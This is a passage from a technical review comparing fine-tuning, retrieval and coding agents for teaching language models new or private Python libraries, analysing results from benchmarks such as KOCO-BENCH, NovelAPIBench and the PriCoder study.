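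The form of the training text made a bigger difference. When the team trained on pairs of request and code instead of raw files, pass@1 rose to 8.9% and the average pass rate to 19.4%, the highest of any method they tried on this model. The model solved 13 functions instead of 8, and the gain came from smolagents, where it solved 7 instead of 2. In a smaller test of the same issue, *In-Cell Learning* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on signature listings for 67 functions and other items from a new library. When asked for a parameter by its position, the model was right only 2.7% of the time, but this rose to 31% when the training text also stated the parameters' order in ordinary sentences.

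Retrieval also improved slightly with embeddings instead of BM25. Pass@1 rose from 7.4% to 8.8%, a gain of one function in model optimization, while the average pass rate stayed at 18.9%. Jiang and colleagues call all these gains marginal. That is fair given how many tasks remained unsolved, but the result for pairs means that the scores for raw files don't represent fine-tuning in general.

### Learning a second framework

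A company might want one model to learn several frameworks, one after another. To test whether learning a new framework makes a model forget an earlier one, Jiang and colleagues fully fine-tuned a model on one framework, then on a second, and tested it again on tasks for the first. When both frameworks came from the same domain, pass@1 stayed at 7.1% and the average pass rate rose slightly, from 12.8% to 13.5%. When the second came from a different domain, pass@1 fell to 3.6% and the average pass rate to 11.1%. The team suggests that related frameworks reinforce each other, while unrelated ones overwrite what the model learned before.

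The halving of pass@1 probably reflects just one fewer solved function. Reinforcement learning is the only domain with two frameworks that have code tasks, and together they have about 53 functions. Each framework therefore has fewer than 53, and scores of 7.1% and 3.6% would fit solving two functions out of 28 and then one. The fall in average pass rate is better evidence because it draws on many more unit tests, but it is only 1.7 points.

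Bohnet and colleagues showed with Gemma that forgetting is a real risk. Jiang and colleagues suggest mixing some of the earlier text into later training, which is a sensible precaution. Their experiment provides little evidence about whether unrelated frameworks do more harm than related ones. Testing that would require many pairs of frameworks and second corpora of similar size, since a longer second round of training could cause more forgetting whatever its subject.

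### Coding agents

Coding agents solved far more of the tasks. These programs let a language model search files, write code and run it over many turns, and here they had access to the corpus and the project folder. Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic, scored 34.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 6.1% from the prompt alone. On RAG-Anything, Claude Code solved five of the eight functions. No model had solved any of these without an agent, and neither fine-tuning nor retrieval had helped Qwen solve them.

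Claude Code read and wrote an average of 619,923 tokens per function, about 350 times as many as Sonnet 4.5 without an agent. Weighting the domains equally raises its average score, because each RAG-Anything function it solved adds about 3 points. Counting every function equally, it solved about 36 of the 131, or 27%. In the reinforcement learning domain, its average pass rate was 26.4%, slightly below the 28.6% of the same model without an agent.

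Access to the documentation was not enough. Two open-source agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, scored 18.5% and 17.5% with Sonnet 4.5. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct they scored 4.5% and 3.6%, below the 5.2% that model scored without an agent. Jiang and colleagues found that the agents running on Qwen often got stuck repeating the same searches or lost track of the function they were supposed to write.

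An agent can also run its code and use the error messages to correct invented calls, even without documentation. So the experiment does not separate the benefit of looking things up from the benefit of testing in the agents' scores. Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and current agents would probably do better.

Agents had more trouble with knowledge that isn't stated in the documentation. In a separate trial, the team had Claude Code write whole projects with VeRL. Claude Code got the general structure right, but some of the parts it wrote worked only in isolation, for instance because they expected different data formats. Other code had no syntax errors but conflicted with how VeRL runs, particularly during training.

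### Scores and corpus size

Jiang and colleagues plotted the average pass rate on code tasks against corpus size, in millions of tokens, for full fine-tuning, LoRA and retrieval. With full fine-tuning and LoRA, the average pass rate was lower on frameworks with larger corpora. They found no such relation for retrieval.

They conclude that "incorporating more domain-specific data paradoxically hinders learning effectiveness", but elsewhere they describe the same result as diminishing returns, which would mean that extra text still helps, but less with each addition. If extra text hinders learning, a model trained on half of the VeRL corpus could do better on VeRL tasks than one trained on all of it. The experiment can't support either claim because they didn't train a model on only part of any framework's corpus.

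The finding comes from comparing different frameworks, and larger frameworks may simply be harder to use. A typical task in a small library like `tidelog` might be to average some readings, while a library fifty times its size might coordinate training across hundreds of processors. A model would probably do worse on tasks for the larger library no matter how much of the documentation it had read.

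The scores of the untrained model show how much the tasks differ in difficulty. This table gives the average pass rate by domain (percent):

| Domain | Base model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Retrieval (BM25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 11.4 | 12.9 | 16.1 | 23.7 |
| Agents | 17.1 | 16.1 | 14.0 | 12.8 |
| Retrieval systems | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Model optimization | 33.4 | 24.4 | 21.9 | 38.9 |

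Before any training, the scores ranged from 0 to 33%. Full fine-tuning changed them by at most 9 points and left their ranking unchanged. A plot of fine-tuned scores against corpus size therefore mostly shows which frameworks have difficult tasks. It would be better to plot each score's change from the base model, but the analysis of corpus size left the base model out.

That correction could change the result a great deal. Model optimization scored highest after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning also lowered its score the most, from 33.4% to 24.4%. Its corpus may be one of the smaller ones, since a negative trend means that high-scoring frameworks generally have small corpora. If so, fine-tuning did the most harm with a small corpus, and a plot of the changes in score would show a weaker trend or even the opposite one.

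The small number of frameworks is a further problem. Only five have code tasks, so the plot can have at most five corpus sizes for each method, and one of the five frameworks, RAG-Anything, scored zero under every method. With so few points, one unusual framework could create or hide a trend.

The best argument for the team's interpretation is that retrieval did not show the same trend. If large frameworks were merely harder, retrieval should have scored lower on them too. The argument is weaker because retrieval, unlike fine-tuning, could also draw on the project's own code, which may help most in complicated projects where a function depends on many others. Retrieval's effect also varied, doubling the average pass rate in reinforcement learning but lowering it in agents. With five frameworks, a large gain on one or two could flatten a downward trend.

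### What else changes with size

Even if larger corpora do lead to worse models, the cause might be the training procedure. Jiang and colleagues used the same settings for every framework, with five passes over each corpus. Over those five passes, a model trains on about 2,400 pieces of 2,048 tokens if its corpus has 1 million tokens, and about 9,800 if it has 4 million. The model with the larger corpus therefore gets four times as many weight updates, all from raw files that contain no user requests. It may lose more of its ability to follow instructions, whether or not it has trouble storing the new facts. Fewer passes or a lower learning rate might prevent this.

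Studies in other fields have had the same difficulty. *Honest Small Decision Models for Finance* (2026) compared adapters trained on 1,857 and on 15,640 examples of financial decisions. Those trained on the larger set showed 1.7 to 3.8 times as much loss in general decision-making. But the sets also differed in task difficulty and the number of wrong labels, and the larger one required more training steps. The paper therefore reports only an association between size and loss.

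Larger training sets are not always associated with more damage. In *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning on four corpora lowered accuracy on multiple-choice tests by 1.6 points on average. The damage tended to be slightly smaller for larger training sets, with a correlation of −0.27. Four corpora, like five frameworks, are too few to support a general rule. The two papers also measured losses on existing tests, whereas KOCO-BENCH tests how well a model uses what it has just trained on.

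*Code2LoRA* (2026), which introduces a method for generating a separate adapter for each code repository, reports how often a model's answers exactly matched the correct ones for repositories of different sizes. On one group of repositories, a model that had not been fine-tuned did slightly better when the repository was larger, with a correlation of 0.19 between its accuracy and the logarithm of repository size. On another group the correlation was 0.04. So size can be related to difficulty before any fine-tuning, and the strength of the relation depends on which repositories the researchers choose. In KOCO-BENCH, the relation could easily go the other way, with larger frameworks being harder.

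### An experiment that would isolate corpus size

To separate size from difficulty, researchers would have to use the same test throughout on one large framework, such as a version of `tidelog` with 4,000 functions. They would choose a set of test tasks and identify the parts of the corpus that each task requires, such as the manual page for `resample` and the page with the -999 rule. These parts would form the smallest corpus. Each larger corpus would contain the previous one and an equal amount of text from the rest of the framework, up to the full documentation and source code.

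Every model would then have read everything it needed for the test. The tasks would stay the same, so their difficulty could not explain a fall in scores as the corpus grew. The researchers would also test the untrained model and run retrieval on the same series of corpora, with the project's code available to both methods or to neither.

Researchers comparing corpus sizes would have to choose the training settings again for each size, using a separate set of tasks. Otherwise a fall in the scores might only mean that the settings suited small corpora. There is also no neutral way to keep the amount of training constant. If every corpus gets five passes, one that is sixteen times as large gets sixteen times as many training steps, but if every corpus gets the same number of steps, the model trains on the page about `resample` a sixteenth as often. Running the experiment both ways would show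 whether the lower scores come from too much training overall or too little practice on the relevant pages.

The kind of text added also matters, so in another series the researchers could replace the additional `tidelog` text with the same amount of code from an unrelated library. If the scores fell just as much, the extra length or training would be a likely cause. If they fell only with the `tidelog` text, the model might be confusing similar functions. With LoRA, the researchers could also raise the rank, since a larger adapter should reduce the drop in scores if the smaller one had too little capacity.

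Such an experiment would need many more tasks than KOCO-BENCH has, or easier ones. To detect a change from 6% to 8% reliably with independent sets of tasks, researchers would need about 2,500 functions for each model. Giving every model the same functions would reduce that number, but 131 would probably still be too few. Using short tasks would take less work. A test that asks for one correct call to `resample` depends on two or three details instead of ten or more, so it would show a loss of knowledge that a test asking for a 52-line function might miss.

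## 856 new functions: what retrieval supplies and what fine-tuning adds

NovelAPIBench, which Liu and colleagues built, has many more tasks than KOCO-BENCH, and they are much shorter. Each task centres on one new or changed function, and the model typically fills a gap of 3 to 15 lines. The results suggest that retrieval supplies the details of a function, while fine-tuning on some functions makes a model better at using the documentation of others.

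### Finding functions the model does not know

Liu and colleagues started from 21 Python libraries. For each library, they installed the last release before December 2023 and the newest release, then used a program to list the public functions, classes and methods (all called "functions" here) that were new or had a changed signature. This produced 2,600 candidates, and the team could assemble all four parts of the documentation for 1,893 of them: signature, examples, description and source code. The signature part includes the function's full name and an explanation of each argument.

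GPT-5-mini then wrote the tasks. One tests `kaiser_sinc_filter1d`, a new function in the diffusers library that builds an audio filter. The prompt describes the filter and gives its settings but does not name the function, and the model being tested has to write the call. The benchmark's monitor checks for this call and compares its result, or its arguments, with those of a reference solution. It does not check what the program later does with the filter, so a pass shows only that the model used this function properly.

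A task stayed in the benchmark only if the model under test failed it three times without documentation, so each model has its own set of tasks. GPT-5-mini also had to solve each task at least once in three attempts with the full documentation, which removed broken or impossible tasks. The set for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the main test model, has 1,670 tasks on 856 functions, of which 688 are new and 168 have a changed signature.

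This selection guarantees a closed-book score near zero (0.8% here), but it removed few tasks, because the model had failed all three attempts on 2,145 of the 2,329 tasks, or 92%. Many of the functions are obscure, and without documentation a model can hardly guess a name like `kaiser_sinc_filter1d`.

### What the documentation has to contain

With oracle context, Liu and colleagues could put any combination of the four parts in the prompt. The main results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct were (pass@1, percent):

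| Documentation in the prompt | All tasks | New functions | Changed functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 43.0 | 39.6 | 58.8 |
| Examples | 67.2 | 68.5 | 61.2 |
| Signature and examples | 69.5 | 69.1 | 71.4 |
| All four parts | 71.4 | 70.6 | 74.8 |

Examples alone came within about four points of the full documentation. An example gives the function's name and shows a working call, so the model can adapt it instead of assembling a call from a list of arguments. Source code alone gave 50.0%. The description alone gave only 3.2%, and only 14% of the model's answers called the right function. This score is a poor measure of the description's value, because a description may not include the function's name. Adding the description to the signature raised the score from 43.0% to 46.9%, so it helped a little once the model knew the name.

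Adding the signature to the examples made almost no difference for new functions but added ten points for changed functions. All six models in the study showed this difference. An example may leave out the argument that changed. One function in diffusers, for instance, gained an argument called `output_type`, which makes it return a PyTorch tensor instead of a NumPy array. An example that relies on the default would look the same before and after the change, while the signature lists the new argument.

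The advantage of examples is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests. GPT-5-mini had the same examples in its context when it wrote the tasks, so the answers tended to resemble them. Liu and colleagues generated fresh examples and repeated the test on 1,617 of the tasks. The score with examples alone fell from 67.8% to 61.0%, still well above the 44.5% for signatures. But for changed functions, fresh examples alone scored 8 points lower than the signature alone. Someone documenting version 2 of `tidelog` should therefore print the new signature of `resample` and not rely on a sample call.

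An earlier study, *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also found that examples help more than descriptions or parameter lists. It covered 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries, including Polars and GeoPandas, and retrieval raised the models' scores by 83 to 220%. But each task was an example from the documentation with one line removed, and in most experiments the search could still retrieve the complete example, so a model could copy the missing line. The team chose this setup to find the upper limit of what retrieval can do. Because it clearly favors examples, the fresh examples in NovelAPIBench are better evidence of how much examples help.

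Even complete documentation left many tasks unsolved. Liu and colleagues sorted the tasks into three levels by how much code surrounds the call. With all four parts of the documentation in the prompt, Qwen solved 86% of the easy tasks, 67% of the medium ones and 44% of the hard ones. Larger models did better with the same documentation. On 1,476 tasks shared by three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, the score was 71.6% with 7 billion parameters, 85.0% with 14 billion and 85.4% with 32 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model therefore fails partly because it is worse at using documentation.

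### How much search loses

A real system has to find the documentation first. Liu and colleagues pooled the documentation of all the libraries in a field, such as data science, and cut it into chunks of up to 512 words. A small embedding model then picked five chunks for each task. Pass@1 fell from 71.4% to 51.0% with all four parts available, and from 69.5% to 49.4% with only the signature and examples.

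The most obvious cause is that the search misses the function. It returned at least one chunk about the right function for 77% of the tasks, and the results differ sharply between these tasks and the rest:

| | Tasks | Oracle context | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search found the function | 1,292 | 74.7% | 65.3% |
| Search missed the function | 378 | 60.1% | 1.9% |
| All tasks | 1,670 | 71.4% | 51.0% |

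About 220 of the lost solutions were on tasks where the search missed the function, and about 120 were on tasks where it found the function. So about a third of the loss would remain even if the search always returned something about the right function. Liu and colleagues also looked at 960 tasks for which the search found the function under four versions of the documentation. On these tasks, the loss with all four parts was 6.4 points.

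The remaining loss has two likely causes. The search may return only part of the function's documentation, such as the source code without the examples, or the model may pick a similar function described in another chunk. On the 960 tasks, the loss was 3.9 points with signatures alone, and there was none with signatures and descriptions. A list of arguments does not always show which of five related functions suits the task, and a description makes this clearer. The loss was larger with documentation in all four parts, which is much longer, so the program had to split it more often. Both problems probably contribute, but the experiment did not vary them separately.

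Some of the 20-point gap is due to this particular search program. Its embedding model reads only the first 512 tokens of a chunk, and 81% of the chunks were longer than that when all four parts were included. Shorter chunks, or an embedding model that reads long ones in full, would probably do better. However, each pool held the documentation of only 130 to 668 functions, and a larger index could make the search harder.

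### Training on other functions

To test fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues split the tasks by function. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 1,502 tasks covering 722 functions and tested it on 348 tasks covering 178 others. No function appeared in both groups, so the test measures transfer (whether practice with some functions helps with others) rather than memorisation of the training functions.

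They compared two kinds of training, both using LoRA at rank 64 and three passes over the data. Standard SFT paired each task with its solution and included no documentation. RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning), a method from 2024, trains the model with documents in the prompt, some of them irrelevant. In this version, the prompt contained the full documentation of the right function and of two other functions, in random order. A fifth of the examples left out the right function's documentation. The model therefore had to find the useful document among irrelevant ones, and sometimes had to solve the task without it.

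The team also tried three methods of knowledge editing, which tries to change particular facts in a model without ordinary training. GRACE stores corrections in a table inside the model and applies one when an input resembles the text it was made for. MEMIT calculates changes to a few weight matrices directly from a formula. AlphaEdit-LoRA, the team's own variant of an existing method, trains an adapter but restricts it to changes that should disturb little of what the model already knows. The results were (pass@1 on the 348 tasks, percent):

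| | Without documentation | With the right documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.3 | 71.3 |
| SFT | 2.3 | 82.8 |
| RAFT | 1.7 | 85.3 |
| GRACE | 0.3 | 70.1 |
| MEMIT | 1.7 | 72.1 |
| AlphaEdit-LoRA | 1.1 | 75.6 |

Without documentation, every method scored close to zero, as expected, since practice with one function cannot teach the name of another. With documentation, SFT solved 40 more tasks than the untrained model, and RAFT solved 49 more. RAFT's lead is only nine tasks, and the team trained each model once, so a second run could easily reverse the order.

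SFT improved the model's use of documentation even though its training prompts contained none. The errors suggest that SFT taught the model to call the documented function instead of writing its own code. Given the documentation, the untrained model wrote its own code in 24 of the 348 tasks, compared with once after SFT and once after RAFT. Errors in choosing the function, which include these cases, fell from 33 to 5 with SFT, which accounts for most of its gain. Errors in the surrounding program fell only from 37 to 35 with SFT, but to 27 with RAFT. The RAFT result therefore better supports the team's view that training also helps a model fit a call into the rest of the code.

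So SFT probably taught mainly a habit of calling the library's function whenever one exists. All the training tasks rewarded this, and so did the test. The habit is useful with a real framework, because a hand-written average of tide readings may work today but will miss later corrections to `resample`. Larger models mostly have the habit already. Without fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder wrote its own version of the function in 7.2% of tasks, compared with 1.4% for the 14-billion model and 1.0% for the 32-billion model, though each model was tested on its own set of tasks. Fine-tuning would probably help the larger models less.

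The scores of 82.8% and 85.3% also depend on oracle context. Liu and colleagues did not test the trained models with documentation from their search program. That would have been the natural test of RAFT, which trains a model to cope with irrelevant documents.

None of the editing methods gave a clear improvement. AlphaEdit-LoRA's gain of 4.3 points could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 9.4. But the test did not suit these methods, because they are meant to insert particular facts, and the team inserted facts about some functions and then tested the model on others. The result shows that editing does little for the general use of documentation, but not whether it could teach a model the new signature of `resample`.

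Liu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on whether SFT can teach the functions themselves. They took 296 functions with three tasks each, trained the model on two tasks and tested it on the third, without documentation. With the usual settings the model scored 1.9%. With ten passes over the training data and a learning rate five times as high, it scored 19.5%, while a model trained with the same settings on other functions scored 1.9%. So the model did learn something about the functions from training, but the untrained model scored 65.6% on the same tasks when it had the documentation. Two worked tasks are not much to learn a function from, however, and on two private libraries Zhang and colleagues got better results from training than from perfect documentation.

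### Libraries the model knows in an older version

Little of what a model already knows conflicts with a new function. But when a function has changed, the documentation in the prompt contradicts the many examples of the old usage the model has seen.

Ashik and colleagues tested this conflict with 270 real updates to Python libraries, all released after December 2023. The eleven models, the newest from early 2025, had training data that ended before then. Each model received a short description of the update, with or without the full documentation, and had to write example code using the updated function. The team measured the adoption rate, which is the share of answers that GPT-5-mini judged to make at least some use of the update. They also measured the executable rate, which is the share of those answers that run without an error.

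On average, documentation raised the adoption rate from 75% to 93% and the executable rate from 43% to 66%. The executable rate leaves out answers that did not adopt the update, so it overstates how often a user would get working code. Across all answers, models with full documentation both adopted the update and produced a program that ran in about 73% of cases where an old function had a replacement, 61% where the function was new and 50% where an existing function had changed.

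The low figure for changed functions fits the idea that what a model has already learned interferes with learning the update. When a model failed to adopt an update of this kind, the most common error was to use the right function but ignore the change to its arguments. Models can also use a familiar function in place of a new one. When asked to demonstrate NumPy's new `unique_values`, GPT-4o mini called the older `unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`.

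But changed functions were not harder for every model. GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the eleven, succeeded on 68% of them and on 70% of the new functions. In NovelAPIBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct did slightly better on changed functions than on new ones when it had the full documentation. Ashik and colleagues included some much weaker models, with as few as 1.3 billion parameters. When one CodeLlama model adopted a changed function, its code ran only 14% of the time. So the conflict exists, but good documentation seems to overcome much of it in better models.

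Asking the models to reason first, and then to check their code against the documentation and correct it, also raised the average executable rate, from 66% to 74%. Most of the gain came from the check. Checking a finished line against a function's signature may be easier than avoiding a familiar argument while writing it.

Stating the library version in the prompt helps much less than describing the function. In LibEvoBench, Cipollone and colleagues asked models to complete a missing call in real code. A description of the function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points in every model family. Adding the required version gave no further gain. The models had presumably read code for many versions without learning which usage belonged to which. When they had to recall a whole signature for a given version, generally 6 to 14% of their arguments were correct for another version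 instead.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness by running the code. Each of its 328 problems requires a particular version of one of 26 libraries, and most of those versions date from 2021 to 2023, a period the models' training data covered. The large commercial models of early 2025 mostly solved 48 to 51% of the problems. A typical mistake was to pass the seaborn plotting library's old `bw` argument to a version that had replaced it with two others. The models did much better when they saw the error from one test and could try again. GPT-4.1, for example, rose from 48.5% to 63.4%.

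### Training against old habits

Fine-tuning can address this conflict by training the new usage into the weights or by training the model to follow whatever update the prompt describes.

For *CODESYNC*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) chose 220 functions with changed signatures from six Python libraries and collected 15 real uses of each from GitHub. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite every use for both the old and new versions. They trained models on ten of these pairs per function and tested them on the other five, so the test covered the same functions as the training data. The models had 6.7 to 8 billion parameters and answered without documentation.

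Besides SFT, the team tried preference training, which takes a good and a bad answer to the same request and raises the probability of the good one relative to the bad one. This suits a changed function because the old call can serve as the bad answer. For `tidelog`, SFT would only show the model `every="10min"`, while preference training would also teach it to prefer that to `freq="10min"`.

In the main test, models completed a function's arguments and were scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct rose from 5.9 to 18.0 with SFT and to 23.9 with the best preference method. Preference training also gave the highest score for three of the other four models, while SFT did best on CodeLlama. But any overlap with the reference raises BLEU, including a typical style of argument list, and an outdated call can share most of its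 words with the correct one. On multiple-choice questions about the right call, where guessing gives 25%, the same Qwen model scored 32.6% before training, 32.1% after SFT and 37.9% after preference training, so the models had learned less about the changes than the BLEU scores suggest.

The damage to other skills varied by model. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, pass@1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 51.8% to 37.3% after SFT and to 44.0% after SFT with LoRA. Qwen2.5-Coder did not get worse. Wang and colleagues also varied the number of training examples for a group of 32 functions. Ten per function worked better than five, while 20 or 50 added little but did no harm. The study has no retrieval condition, so it cannot show whether any of this training works better than giving the model a page of documentation.

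Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, trained models to follow updates instead. They collected about 2,000 examples, each with a note about a real update, a piece of old code and the same code rewritten for the new version. The model had to produce the rewritten code from the other two. For most of their runs they used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. An answer with invalid syntax scored −2. Otherwise the score was

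$$3.5\,s - 1.5,$$

where $s$ is the similarity between the answer and the correct code, from 0 to 1. A separate part of the score rewarded the right output format. Because similarity varies gradually, a nearly correct rewrite earned more than a poor one. When the team rewarded only exact matches, the gain on the later test fell from 7.4 points to 1.1.

The test used invented updates to real functions, such as a change to the angle unit that `math.sin` accepts. The prompt always described the update, and the model had to write a new function that used it. The table gives pass@1, in percent, on this test and on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval. GRPO and DAPO are two similar reinforcement learning algorithms.

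| | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: updates | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: HumanEval+ | DeepSeek-Coder-7B: updates | DeepSeek-Coder-7B: HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.3 | 84.1 | 59.1 | 71.3 |
| SFT | 69.4 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.0 |
| GRPO | 74.6 | 82.3 | 63.6 | 67.7 |
| DAPO | 78.7 | 81.7 | 63.6 | 68.9 |

With DAPO, the small Qwen model scored slightly higher than the 75.7% of the untrained 32-billion-parameter version. As in NovelAPIBench, the test updates were not in the training data, so the gain came from better use of the prompt. Both studies show that training can improve how a model applies documentation it was not trained on.

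The two studies found different effects from SFT, which added 11.5 points in NovelAPIBench but here added only 2.1 for Qwen and lowered DeepSeek-Coder's score. The most likely reason is how closely the training resembled the test. Liu and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of task, while Wu and colleagues trained models to rewrite old code and tested them on writing new functions. Some of the gain in NovelAPIBench may therefore depend on the form of its tasks and would shrink in ordinary programming.

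The amount of training may also matter. The ReCode paper describes training for 5,000 steps with eight examples per step. If the SFT runs followed that schedule, they went through the 2,000 examples about 20 times, compared with three passes in NovelAPIBench. The extra passes could explain part of the drop on HumanEval+, and a shorter SFT run would have made a fairer comparison with reinforcement learning.

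## Two private libraries where training beat perfect documentation

In NovelAPIBench, a fine-tuned model still needed the documentation to do well. But with two other libraries, Zhang and colleagues found that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters usually did better after training on a library than with the right documentation in the prompt. The models trained on thousands of short programs that they had written themselves and the researchers' software had tested.

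Companies rarely open their private code to researchers, so Zhang and colleagues used two recent public libraries, both released in June 2024. One, ndonnx, has 179 functions for calculating with arrays of numbers, in the style of NumPy. The other, numba-cuda, has 725 functions for running Python code on graphics processors. To check that the models did not already know the libraries, the team gave them each function's name and asked for its signature. The highest accuracy was 0.2% on ndonnx and 7.3% on numba-cuda. The team attributes the higher figure to easily guessed signatures, but numba-cuda also continues part of an older library, Numba, so the models had probably already seen some of its functions.

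GPT-5.2 drafted more than 500 tasks per library, and five student authors selected and corrected them. This left 169 tasks for ndonnx and 187 for numba-cuda, with about nine unit tests per task. The tasks require an average of 4.6 functions for ndonnx and 6.7 for numba-cuda, while those in NovelAPIBench centre on one function.

### Right signatures, wrong calls

On numba-cuda, oracle context (here only signatures and descriptions) raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@1 from 8.1% to only 13.1%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama rose from 35.9% to 44.2%, so a larger model did not solve the problem either.

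The faulty call to `ndonnx.where` mentioned earlier came from a task that asked for the ratio of two arrays, with a fallback value wherever the divisor was zero. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct wrote:

```python
quotient = ndonnx.divide(x, y)
zero_denominator = ndonnx.where(y == 0)    # crashes: a and b are missing
quotient = ndonnx.where(zero_denominator, fallback, quotient)
```

The last line passes three arguments, as the signature requires, so the model was able to follow the signature. But NumPy's own `where` also accepts a condition alone, and the model probably used that familiar form in the line before.

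Oracle context cut calls to nonexistent functions from 26% of all ndonnx calls to under 2%, averaged over three small models. But the models used only 47% of the functions on the benchmark's list for each task. Some of the others may not have been necessary, since a program can often reach the same result another way. Even so, these models had more trouble choosing and combining functions than getting their names right.

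### How a model writes its own training text

Zhang and colleagues tried the obvious way to get training pairs for a private library, which is to put the whole documentation in a prompt and ask a language model for tasks with solutions. They used DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on ndonnx. Of 200 samples, 84% used fewer than four functions and 57% had obvious runtime errors. Many of the samples without such errors may still have failed to do the requested task. The model lacks knowledge of the library, so it produces simple tasks that use few functions, and it gets many of the calls wrong.

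The team's method, PriCoder, addresses these problems in six steps:

1. A program picks one to five functions from the library, favouring those that few samples have used so far.
2. The model receives their signatures and descriptions, and writes a request and a solution. It may leave some of the functions out, because a random selection does not always fit together.
3. Once there are enough of these simple samples, the program picks a few at a time, and the model combines them into a harder task.
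4. Every new sample goes through three checks. A parser tests the syntax. The model then writes unit tests, and the solution must pass them. Finally, the model judges whether the request is realistic and whether the solution fulfils it.
5. The program discards any sample that fails a check and continues until it has 20,000 samples for ndonnx or 6,000 for numba-cuda. Two thirds of them are combined tasks.
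6. The model trains on the samples for one pass, using LoRA, with no documentation in the prompt.

For `tidelog`, a simple sample might average a record over ten-minute intervals. A combined sample might load two records, average each and find the times when they differ most.

Most of the discarded samples fail the unit tests. Of the samples with valid syntax, 44% of those by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct passed the tests, but only 15% of those by DeepSeek-Coder. Only about one in eight of DeepSeek-Coder's samples passed all three checks, so it must have written about 160,000 to end up with 20,000. Nearly all of the computing time therefore goes into writing the samples. Qwen took about 15 hours on eight graphics processors to write them, and 33 minutes on two to train on them.

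Running the code also adds information that the documentation lacks. A solution that calls `where` with one argument crashes, so it never enters the training text. The check is weaker for errors that don't cause a crash, because a model that overlooks the -999 rule in `tidelog` would probably write unit tests that overlook it too.

To find out which steps matter, the team trained Qwen on data made without some of them. Pass@1 on ndonnx was 48.0% with the full method, 43.9% without the three checks, and 44.9% without the combined tasks. Training on samples from the single large prompt gave only 33.0%, most likely because those samples used only 72 of the 179 functions, while each of the other sets used all of them. So the most useful step may be the simplest one, in which a program rather than the model chooses the functions.

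### Training against retrieval

The table gives pass@1 in percent. Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama are the three small models named above, and a dash means the team did not run the test.

| | ndonnx: Qwen | ndonnx: DeepSeek | ndonnx: Llama | numba-cuda: Qwen | numba-cuda: DeepSeek | numba-cuda: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 23.4 | 20.4 | 15.9 | 16.0 | 10.6 | 8.1 |
| Plain retrieval | 28.4 | 15.0 | 15.7 | 16.7 | 8.1 | 6.8 |
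| EpiGen | 28.8 | 16.9 | 11.7 | 16.5 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| CAPIR | 29.4 | 18.8 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| Oracle context | 52.6 | 38.1 | 30.4 | 25.0 | 18.0 | 13.1 |
| Four retrieved programs | 41.9 | – | 22.1 | 31.0 | – | 17.2 |
| Trained with PriCoder | 48.0 | 48.2 | 32.3 | 35.6 | 24.1 | 23.6 |
| PriCoder and oracle context | 56.4 | 55.4 | 36.8 | 38.2 | 28.7 | 27.8 |
| Trained on source code | 19.8 | – | 5.6 | 2.4 | – | 1.3 |

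EpiGen and CAPIR are earlier retrieval methods that have a language model split the request into smaller tasks and then search for each one. CAPIR also has the model re-rank the results. Training beat both of them and plain retrieval by a wide margin, but they were weak baselines. They found only 19 to 23% of the functions that the ndonnx tasks required and 4 to 10% for numba-cuda, where plain retrieval found about one needed function for every four tasks. A request often describes a goal without mentioning the routine steps, such as converting a list to an array, so a search based on its wording can easily miss the functions for those steps.

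Training beat oracle context, a much stronger baseline, in five of the six cases. The exception was Qwen on ndonnx, which scored 52.6% with oracle context and 48.0% after training. Using both gave the best score in every case.

Combining training with ordinary retrieval usually did not help. On ndonnx, adding retrieval lowered the trained Llama's score from 32.3% to 22.8%. The search returned mostly irrelevant functions, and the model had trained without documentation in its prompt. RAFT, which includes irrelevant documents in the training prompts, might have reduced this problem, but the team did not try it.

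The advantage of training held for somewhat larger models. When the team trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on the programs that the 7-billion-parameter version had written for ndonnx, all three gained 25 to 29 points. The 14-billion-parameter version rose from 24.6% to 53.2%. But a large model with good documentation can do better. On numba-cuda, the untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama with oracle context scored 44.2%, higher than any of the small models even after training.

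### What the "perfect" documentation left out

Oracle context in this experiment contained no usage examples, although examples were the most useful part of the documentation in NovelAPIBench. The training data contained thousands of examples. The comparison therefore changes both whether the knowledge is in the weights or the prompt and whether it includes working code.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to partly separate the effect of the synthetic programs from the effect of training on them. Without training the models, they searched the same collection for the four programs most similar to each request and put those in the prompt. On both libraries, this gave Qwen about three quarters of the gain from training. Llama got 38% of the gain on ndonnx and 59% on numba-cuda. So for Qwen at least, much of PriCoder's benefit comes from having tested programs, and a smaller part comes from training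 on them.

The team did not test a prompt with both the retrieved programs and the right signatures. Such a prompt might well have matched training, especially on ndonnx, where Qwen did better with signatures and descriptions alone. The experiment shows that training can beat a perfect list of functions, but a company could write better documentation than that.

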